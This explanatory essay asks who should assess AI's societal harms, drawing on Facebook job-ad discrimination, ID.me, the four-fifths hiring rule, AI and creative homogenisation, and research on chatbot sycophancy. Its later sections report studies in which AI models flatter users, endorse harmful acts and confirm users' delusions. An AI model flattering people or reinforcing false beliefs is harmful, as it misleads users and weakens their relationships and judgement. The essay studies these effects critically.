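# Who should assess the societal harms of AI: users, specialist evaluators or regulators

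## What is a societal harm of AI, and what does assessing it involve?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to choose which advertisements people see, check the identity of people who claim benefits, advise officials and talk to the public. Some of the damage these systems do falls on a particular person, who can complain about it. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as equal treatment or fair elections. It often builds up from effects too small or too well hidden for any one person to notice. Assessing it involves establishing whether it exists, how large it is, what causes it and whether society should tolerate it. People disagree about who should do this.

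Job advertising on Facebook is a well-documented case. An employer pays Facebook's owner, Meta, to publish a vacancy, and an algorithm decides who sees it. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, placed advertisements for real jobs, let the algorithm choose the audience, and looked at who had seen them. In the United Kingdom, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for a nursery nurse's job and 77% for a psychologist's. Dotto reported for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the organisation found similar biases in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa.

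A woman who would have liked the mechanic's job could not have reported any of this, because she never saw the advertisement and had no way to compare her screen with a man's. The men who saw it had no reason to complain. The pattern appears only when someone compares the two groups, so organisations brought the complaints. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights group, Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled in February 2025 that the algorithm discriminated indirectly by sex. In the United States, according to Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), the complainant was a non-profit, Real Women in Trucking.

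### Individual, collective and societal harm

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. Her *Beyond the individual* (2021) defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest suffers. Her main example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. When its errors lead to discrimination against an identifiable person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, whose members may have nothing in common but their skin colour. Societal harm is damage to an interest of society at large. In this example, people of any colour, including those the system has never scanned, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. This interest is distinct from each person's interest in not being discriminated against.

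Smuha gives two further examples. A campaign that profiles voters and targets them with manipulative messages wrongs those voters and also damages an election in which everybody has a stake. An official who relies on an AI system to award benefits or detect tax fraud, but doesn't know enough to check its output, may wrong a claimant or taxpayer. The official also becomes less accountable for whether the decision is legal, which erodes the rule of law even for people who never deal with that office.

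In all these cases, Smuha argues, the individual's share of the harm may be "negligible or indiscernible" while the damage to society is serious. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to result from repeated use rather than any single use. A legal system that relies on injured individuals to sue will therefore miss much of it, so she looks to environmental law for remedies.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors in US securities filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to the social system, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Their explanation is that harms to the public at large rarely give any individual a claim against the company, so they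 rarely cost it money. This is plausible, but it remains an inference because they studied filings and did not measure costs.

The share of a societal harm that falls on one person is not always small. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes an American, Bill Baine, who went months without unemployment benefit because the identity-checking service ID.me failed to recognise his face. Baine knew that something had gone wrong, but his complaint alone could convey little of the societal harm, which lay in greater inequality and lost trust in public services.

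The line between collective and societal harm is less clear. Tan, a policy researcher, objects that Smuha leaves it vague, and proposes that a harm is societal when it damages the ties between people, including people whom the AI system has not harmed directly. This definition fits political polarisation well, but it fits the rule of law only if a citizen's relation to the state counts as a tie. A rougher test is to ask what harm would remain if every injured member of the group received full compensation. Even if Meta had compensated every woman who missed a suitable vacancy, the societal harm would have remained, because the Dutch labour market would still have steered women towards jobs in nurseries and men towards jobs in garages.

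### The four tasks of assessment

Assessment consists of noticing a possible harm, measuring it, finding its cause, and judging whether it is acceptable. These four tasks require different evidence and skills, as the Facebook case illustrates.

In April 2019 Global Witness noticed a possible harm through a stray statistic in Facebook's public library of advertisements. Only 3% of the people who had viewed an advertisement for jobs at Facebook were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of the site's British users were. This difference gave grounds for suspicion but little more.

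Measuring took an experiment, because a raw number needs a comparison. The ID.me case had none. Thomas and Bartolo report that the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the service was introduced. The drop is alarming, but it does not measure the harm, because some of those who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters and it is unclear how many were people like Baine.

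Finding the cause is harder still. A lopsided audience might reflect the employer's wishes, a real difference in who has the right qualifications, or the algorithm. ProPublica reported that Dolese Bros. wanted drivers of either sex, but 87% of the more than 20,000 people who saw its advertisement were men. The employer's preferences cannot explain that skew, but a difference in qualifications might. The Intercept (2021) described how a team at the University of Southern California controlled for qualifications by running advertisements in pairs. The two jobs in each pair required roughly the same skills, but one employer's workforce was disproportionately male and the other's disproportionately female. Facebook showed the first employer's advertisement to more men and the second's to more women. This is much stronger evidence that the algorithm causes the skew than a single lopsided audience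 would be, however extreme.

Sometimes a harm is obvious and only its cause is hard to establish. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is ...* (2026) concerns workers who allege that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to select people for layoffs. Their difficulty is showing that an AI system contributed to the loss of their jobs.

Chatbots raise several of these difficulties at once. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted, and keeps receiving sympathetic confirmation. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user without good reason. Each reply looks acceptable to a reviewer. If the person grows isolated, the assistant may have caused the isolation,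 the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both. Li and colleagues conclude that such harms are hard to observe, attribute and measure. They add that the standard for calling a change harmful also needs scrutiny, since good advice changes people too.

That last point is the task of judging. Facebook argued in its defence that its system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. Even if that is true, and fewer women than men click on mechanics' jobs, whether an algorithm may act on the difference is a question of fairness and law that more data will not answer. The Dutch Institute decided that an algorithm may not. But a measured difference is not enough to establish discrimination. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the research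 had found differences by age as well as by sex, but that the Institute did not find age discrimination.

None of the four tasks includes the power to enforce a remedy. The Institute's ruling does not bind Meta, although a court would have to consider it. France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave the company three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected that ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). AI safety institutes also lack enforcement power. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these bodies test advanced models but cannot impose fines.

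The distinction matters because "who should assess?" may have a different answer for each task. In the Dutch case, campaigners noticed and measured the pattern, and a public body, the Institute, judged it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the Institute accepted that the outside research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and did not. This let the Institute deal with the question of cause and reach a verdict without a full account of how the algorithm worked, which only Meta could have supplied.

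### The actors

A user is a person who knowingly uses an AI system. An affected person is anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it or have heard of it. The woman who never saw the mechanic's job used Facebook, but she didn't really use its advertising algorithm, so with respect to that algorithm she was an affected person. The difference is important for any scheme that relies on users to report harms.

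Much of the recorded harm from AI falls on people who were not using it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents involving generative AI harmed people or organisations that were not interacting with the system, such as someone who did not know they were the subject of a faked image. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which covers a public database of AI incidents more broadly, found that members of the public were harmed in 39% of cases and users in 35%, with some overlap. Both counts include only reported incidents, so they probably understate harms that nobody can see. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) lists affected users and affected non-users as separate parties to work out who responds to an incident and how.

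The developer builds the AI model or system. The deployer, such as an employer or a hospital, uses it on or for other people. Meta is both in the advertising case, while a government office that buys an identity check from ID.me is only a deployer. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, set rules and impose penalties. The Dutch Institute is not a regulator in this sense because it cannot compel Meta to obey its ruling. Specialist evaluators are people or bodies with training in testing AI systems or measuring their effects. The California researchers qualify, and Global Witness arguably does because of its experiments.

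Specialists produce evaluations, which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, define as systematic assessments of a model's behaviour in context. The definition of "audit" varies more. *Audit Cards* (2025) applies the word to any evaluation process that an organisation carries out systematically. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) also requires an independent auditor, a fixed standard, and a scope that covers the whole system and not just its components. By that definition, most of the AI audits it reviewed were closer to ordinary evaluations. The stricter definition is more useful because readers of an audit then know what assurance to expect.

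First-party evaluation is done by the developer, and third-party evaluation by an outside body. Sources differ on what to call outsiders whom the developer pays. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls them second parties and keeps "third-party" for independent evaluators. Reuel and colleagues scored public reports on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost from 0 to 3 for detail, and developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party reports. The scores reflect how fully a report describes its tests, so a detailed report of a poor test can still score well.

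Evaluations are supposed to show whether a system is trustworthy, which is different from whether people trust it. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude of the person who relies on it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. People misuse a system when they trust it too much and give up something useful when they trust it too little. Trust is also specific, so a person may reasonably trust a system for medical advice but not for legal advice, or trust a product while distrusting the company behind it. A Facebook user may be right to trust the site to deliver her messages, but her satisfaction is not evidence about how it distributes jobs.

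### Who should assess: four positions

One view is that users can judge harms for themselves, and that it hurts a company when dissatisfied users leave or take action against it. Allmendinger and colleagues describe this mechanism for discrimination and breaches of privacy, whose victims can file complaints, seek compensation or stop using the service. This works only if the victims know they have been harmed.

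Another view is that only trained evaluators can assess societal harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes close to this view on safety and security at the leading AI companies, where it calls for auditors with deep expertise who are free from commercial and political influence. Trained evaluators may well be the best at measuring a harm and tracing its cause, but it is less obvious that their training entitles them to decide how much of it the rest of society should accept.

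That doubt leads to the claim that only public authorities may assess societal harms, because only they act on behalf of the society concerned. This argument is about who is entitled to assess harms, so it would hold even if officials were less skilled at statistics than campaigners. However, Thomas and Bartolo report widespread unease about letting governments define "disinformation", a power governments could use to silence dissent, though they think leaving the decision to unaccountable technology companies is hardly better.

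The remaining position gives each task to a different actor. The closest proposals in the literature divide the work by the level at which harm arises. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers have the main responsibility for testing what a system can do, and product makers for testing how people interact with it, while governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study its effects on society. A division by task would split the work within each level. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that some harms to chatbot users, such as a slowly growing emotional dependence, become visible only when someone monitors many conversations together, and that the developer is in the best position to do this. That is a reason to divide the work by task, because the company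 under suspicion would have to detect such a harm, and few people would want the same company to judge it.

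## Why can a single user not see a harm spread across society?

Users can act against a harm only if they have some sign of it, and they usually have none when the harm is spread thinly across a whole population. Training doesn't help much. A professor of statistics who is turned down for a job receives the same rejection email as everyone else. She has no comparison group and cannot see what would have happened without the AI. In other cases, the harm falls on people who don't use the system, or builds up so slowly that nobody notices a change. These obstacles often occur together, and removing one doesn't remove the others.

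### No comparison group

Suppose many employers screen applications with the same AI tool, and applicants from two groups, A and B, are equally qualified. The tool advances 12% of group A and 9% of group B to an interview, so group B's rate is 0.75 times group A's.

In the United States that ratio fails the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or EEOC (1978), the federal agency that deals with discrimination at work, set out in guidelines for employers. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group even if the employer never intended it. The employer must then usually show that the procedure is a valid way of choosing people for the job. Group B would have needed a rate of 9.6% to pass.

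The rule is a rough guide. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. For example, a firm that interviews 12 of 100 applicants from group A and 9 of 100 from group B fails the rule, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

A woman in group B who applies for 40 jobs can expect 3.6 interviews, while an equally qualified member of group A can expect 4.8. Luck alone makes the number of interviews vary with a standard deviation of about 2, so a gap of 1.2 could easily arise by chance. If she compared her results with those of a friend from group A who had also applied for 40 jobs, she would have at least as many interviews as the friend about 40% of the time.

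Detecting the gap reliably takes far more applications. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 0.12 and 0.09. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups' results, which comes to 0.1875. The last term is the square of the gap, 0.0009. The formula gives about 1,630 applicants in each group. Because it squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many applicants.

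At 40 applications a year, one person would need about 41 years to produce that many results, and she would also need the same number from group A. With only 40 applications from each group, the test would detect the gap about 7% of the time, only slightly more often than it would flag a fair tool by mistake. Even if she were told group A's true rate, she would need about 850 applications of her own. All these figures are optimistic because they treat each application as independent, whereas a person with a weak CV tends to be rejected everywhere.

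Even an employer with 500 applicants from each group would detect the gap only about a third of the time. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines let agencies consider results over a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. Across a million applicants from group B, the gap means 30,000 fewer interviews.

A gap that an applicant might notice also doesn't necessarily break the rule. A tool that advances 50% of group A and 41% of group B passes, with a ratio of 0.82. But a woman in group B who applies 40 times would get an average of 3.6 fewer interviews than someone in group A, a difference of more than one standard deviation. She would be more likely to notice this gap than the one produced by the tool that fails.

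Employers are supposed to keep records of their selection rates by sex, race and ethnic group, so the comparison she lacks may exist in their files. But under the guidelines, if the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each part of it. An unequal screening tool could therefore go unexamined if later interviews favoured group B.

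The rule's future is in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI. The agency has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Burrows, a former EEOC chair, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She defends the law on unequal effects as one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable when an AI screener rejects qualified people for reasons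 that even the employer can't explain. Without the guidelines, employers may have less reason to make the comparison, and applicants can't make it themselves.

### No view of what would have happened without the AI

A comparison between groups shows that a tool treats them differently, but not what the tool has changed. Suppose the employers' recruiters had advanced 12% of group A and 8% of group B before the employers bought the tool. The tool would still fail the four-fifths rule, but it would be giving group B 10,000 more interviews per million applicants than the recruiters did. A rejected applicant cannot know whether a recruiter would have advanced her. Researchers cannot know this for any one person either, but they can randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the averages.

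A 2024 experiment gave a clear case of users gaining individually while something they shared got worse. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

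Readers rated stories 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness when the writer had access to one idea, and 8.1% and 9.0% higher when the writer had access to five. Usefulness here meant roughly whether the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Writers who had scored poorly on an earlier creativity test gained most, and the most creative writers gained little.

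Doshi and Hauser measured how alike the stories were by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points on this scale, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. If readers prefer a writer's AI-assisted work, the writer has a reason to keep using AI, but when many writers do so, the stories as a whole become less varied.

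No writer could have seen this shared loss, because she had written only one story and had no version of it from a world without AI. Writers did not notice the benefit to their own work either, since those with access to AI rated their stories no higher than the others did. This counts against the claim in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) that each user experiences AI as enhancing creativity. How well people judge AI's effects on themselves is a separate question from whether they can see its effects on society.

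The experiment is dated, since GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its eight-sentence stories were very short, but later work has mostly found the same pattern. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people who worked without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. Only some of the studies measured diversity, and the 2024 story experiment was one of them, so the diversity result is not wholly independent confirmation. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared people's ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were less diverse in every one, though the size of the difference varied enormously.

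The main challenge to Doshi and Hauser's finding is that they sent the model the same request for every writer on a given topic, so perhaps the stories converged because the ideas did. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the request 30 times and got very similar plots. They then had a model write 300 plots as ten invented characters, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and offered these to a new set of writers. The 97 resulting stories showed no significant loss of diversity. In one analysis, writers with access to a single plot produced more varied stories than writers without AI, but a more conservative analysis did not confirm this.

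The sample was small and had only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, but the margins of error rule out a loss as large as the one in 2024. A greater weakness is that Wan and Kalman did not give the uniform plots to a group of their own, so they compared two experiments with different models and different writers. They also describe the 10.7% and 8.9% as rises in the similarity scores, but those percentages are shares of a range, and the scores rose by only about 1%.

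The harm also depends on when AI enters the work. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. When AI supplied the ideas, the pool of metaphors narrowed. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, though the wording of the explanations grew more alike. Using AI only for explanations was less harmful but also less rewarding. AI-supplied ideas raised readers' ratings of how apt and well explained the metaphors were, for both native and non-native speakers of English, while help with the explanation alone did little for most non-native speakers.

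So the loss of variety depends on how people use AI and how companies set it up. That is encouraging for designers, but individual users still can't see the loss. A writer who receives a good plot idea cannot tell whether the model has offered much the same one to thousands of others. *The convergence paradox* points out that lost diversity is a statistic about a set of texts, and that people in a market that has become uniform may still feel distinctive.

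### Costs that fall on people who are not users

Even a user who knows everything about her own case may have nothing to report, because the harm falls on someone else. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm from a transaction that falls on people other than the buyer and seller.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that customers in a well-informed market pay less for an unsafe product or refuse to buy it, which gives the company a reason to make it safer. Part of the problem with AI is that customers are not well informed. They cannot inspect a complex machine learning model for themselves, any more than they can inspect aviation software. But information alone would not be enough. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. The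 fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside, who at least had a reason to care because they shared the danger.

The people harmed by an AI system can be different from the people who buy it. When a court system uses a biased tool to assess defendants before trial, the defendants suffer more than the institution that bought it. The woman who applied for 40 jobs is also affected by a tool she doesn't use, and the recruiter who uses it sees the shortlist but not the applicants left off it. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harms of this kind. They add that some of the harm may fall on future generations, who can neither complain nor switch to another company.

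Users sometimes cause the harm themselves without knowing it. Thomas and Bartolo point out that data from exercise-tracking apps, even without names, can reveal where soldiers train, although each runner has shared only a route. They also note that disinformation and the loss of trust it brings affect people who never use social media.

Even a user who sees the harm may do nothing about it. Smuha distinguishes three problems. The knowledge gap problem is that people often don't notice a harm, or cannot prove it or its cause. The threshold problem is that a person's own share of the harm may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge. The egocentrism problem is that people may accept a practice in return for personal gain, which also makes it harder for others to object on their behalf. Better information would help with the knowledge gap, but a well-informed person can still decide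 that a free and useful service is worth a small harm to strangers.

### Effects that build up slowly

Pollution can be similarly hard for one person to detect. Thomas and Bartolo imagine a chemical plant that releases waste into the air once a week. People living nearby may not know the air is polluted, and anyone who develops asthma cannot easily link it to the plant because asthma has other possible causes. The releases may also do great damage in total even if each one does little.

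Slow harms also tend to have many causes. Smuha describes how components from different makers can interact within one AI system, how several people may shape the way an organisation uses that system, and how networks of organisations may use it at once. There may be no single cause to find, even for an investigator with time and access.

Research on creative work suggests a further difficulty, which is that the early signs can point the wrong way. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected scientific hypotheses and very short stories from people working alone, from AI, and from the two together. They then combined these texts in different proportions to simulate a population in which more and more people adopt AI. They define the diversity of a pool as the average difference between two texts picked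 at random from it. If a share x of the population uses AI, this gives:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

H is the average difference between two texts written without AI, A is the average difference between two written with it, and M is the average difference between one of each. Diversity is the average difference across all pairs of texts. When few people use AI, most pairs that include an AI-assisted text also include an unaided one, so M affects diversity much more than A does. Suppose, for illustration, that H = 0.50, A = 0.30 and M = 0.55. Diversity rises to about 0.51 when a sixth of the population uses AI, returns to 0.50 when a third does, and falls to 0.30 when everyone does. Someone who checked early would have concluded that AI was making the culture more varied.

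In the actual data, several curves did peak at partial adoption when the AI drew on a mixture of five models and a range of personas. With a single model, diversity generally fell as adoption rose, while quality improved. The loss of diversity was usually smaller when people wrote the final text themselves. Nguyen and colleagues did not watch anyone adopt AI over time, so their curves are projections from a few controlled tasks. The curves still show why a user's impressions are a poor guide, because she sees the pool of texts at only one level of adoption, and her own decision to use AI barely changes that level.

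### Where the argument stops

Some societal harms are obvious. A stock market crash caused by trading algorithms becomes public within minutes, and people who censor themselves because they know they are under surveillance are aware of what they have lost. After ID.me failed to recognise his face, the claimant Bill Baine spent weeks looking at a screen that always showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes. Anyone in that queue could tell that a public service had got worse, and could reasonably guess that other people were stuck too. People can notice such harms without a sample of 1,630 because the effect is large or sudden and they remember how things were before. They may still be unable to find the cause. According to Thomas and Bartolo, a journalist eventually suggested to Baine that his poor internet connection might be to blame and that he should try a public library in another town.

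A user who cannot prove a harm may still have grounds to suspect one, and some of those grounds do not depend on the user's own results. A job applicant might learn that the data behind a hiring tool does not sufficiently reflect workers like her, which Burrows gives as a reason that such tools can shut out qualified people. The odd figure that first made Global Witness suspicious of Facebook was public, so any user could have looked it up.

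Her own results are also some evidence. Suppose the woman in group B gets no interviews from 40 applications. That would happen to about 2.3% of people with a 9% chance of an interview per application, and to about 0.6% of people with a 12% chance, so the result is nearly four times as likely if the tool is biased in the way described. If she had thought there was a 10% chance of such a bias, she should now put it at about 30%, which justifies asking questions but is a poor basis for an accusation.

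Most victims of the bias would have much weaker grounds for suspicion. Three interviews from 40 applications is a typical result for group B, but it is only about one and a half times as likely with the bias as without it. A fair tool would also make some people suspicious. If every application had a 12% chance of leading to an interview, about 4% of people who applied 40 times would still get one interview or none. Among 25,000 applicants, that is nearly 1,000 people with an understandable grievance who had not been discriminated against. Their inboxes would look the same as those of people whom a biased tool had turned away.

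## Can users judge the harm that AI does to them?

A job applicant cannot see the data that would show whether a hiring tool is biased. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is in a better position to judge harm, because she reads the whole conversation and experiences the results. If people judge such effects on themselves accurately, a company or a government could learn a good deal about harm by collecting their ratings. But more ratings won't help if most people misjudge the effects in the same direction. Much of the evidence on how accurately people judge these effects concerns sycophancy, because researchers can vary how much an AI system flatters people and then ask what they thought of it.

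### Flattery that people rate as good advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. Human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The third described 6,560 potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

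The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a proportional increase. The figure was 50% in the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. According to the preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts and every poster had been in the wrong, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with half of them. The advice requests are better evidence because they compare models with people on the same questions. But the rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, and the typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a third of the requests.

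The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested 17 models, some much newer, for a narrower form of flattery. They asked each model whether something was good or bad, then asked again in a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference. The share of replies that switched sides ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models generally switched less. Flattery may therefore be less common now than in 2025, at least in this form.

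To find out how flattery affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They registered their plans before collecting the data. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute for which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

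The table shows the differences, in points on scales from 1 to 7, between the people who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
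| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, these differences mean that people were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The preprint covered only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people.

Participants often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". In the preprint, people who talked to the critical version used such words about equally often, so participants couldn't tell which version they had by how objective it seemed. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

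Users may fail to notice flattery partly because the problem is what the reply leaves out. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Users can check a false statement, but they may not notice that the other person's side is missing, especially when the reply is based on their own account.

The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence that people misjudge effects on themselves. Nobody received a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who felt justified afterwards may have been right.

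*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that the critical replies may explain part of the earlier result, though the two papers, which share some authors, measured different things.

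Their longest experiment found a harm that participants would have struggled to trace to the AI. For three weeks, people discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while a control group used none. Those with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. A participant could have noticed that she found seeing her friends slightly less rewarding, but she had little reason to connect this with a chatbot she found helpful.

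### What happens in real conversations

Experiments show what effects flattery can have, but not how often they occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. In their example, she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth first, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

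Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorting a user's view of reality is severe if the AI confirms her delusion about a government plot. The potential for distorting her values is severe if she systematically hands her moral judgements to the AI, and for her actions it is severe if she lets the AI make many decisions in different parts of her life.

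Severe potential for harm was rare. Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Personal topics were riskier than technical ones, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Their rates for values and actions would give about 48,000 and 17,000, though some conversations are probably counted more than once. These are numbers of conversations rather than people, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. The calculation assumes that every chatbot behaves like Claude and attracts similar users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect.

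The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's scores fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a score within that margin could still confuse moderate with severe. The ratings also measure potential harm rather than actual harm. When Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, they found that users had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and taken an action that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures likely underestimates, since someone who later regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

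To find out what users thought of such conversations, they examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample average. This suggests that whatever was wrong with these conversations did not put users off. It doesn't show that users preferred the harmful part, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better reply.

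The ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values. In about 50 such cases, users had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and the phrases recorded in the analysis include "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Users who adopted false beliefs were the exception, and they continued to rate the conversations above average. Another group of about 50 cases included people who came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was stalking them. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most expressed continued belief rather than regret. This finding is tentative because it comes from a language model's summary and each case covers only one conversation, so someone who stopped believing a week later would still be counted as a believer.

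The contrast makes sense if people learn about harm mainly from its consequences. When an AI-drafted message leads to an argument, the sender finds out quickly. But someone who believes they are under secret surveillance may never get such clear feedback, because they can treat any objection as part of the plot.

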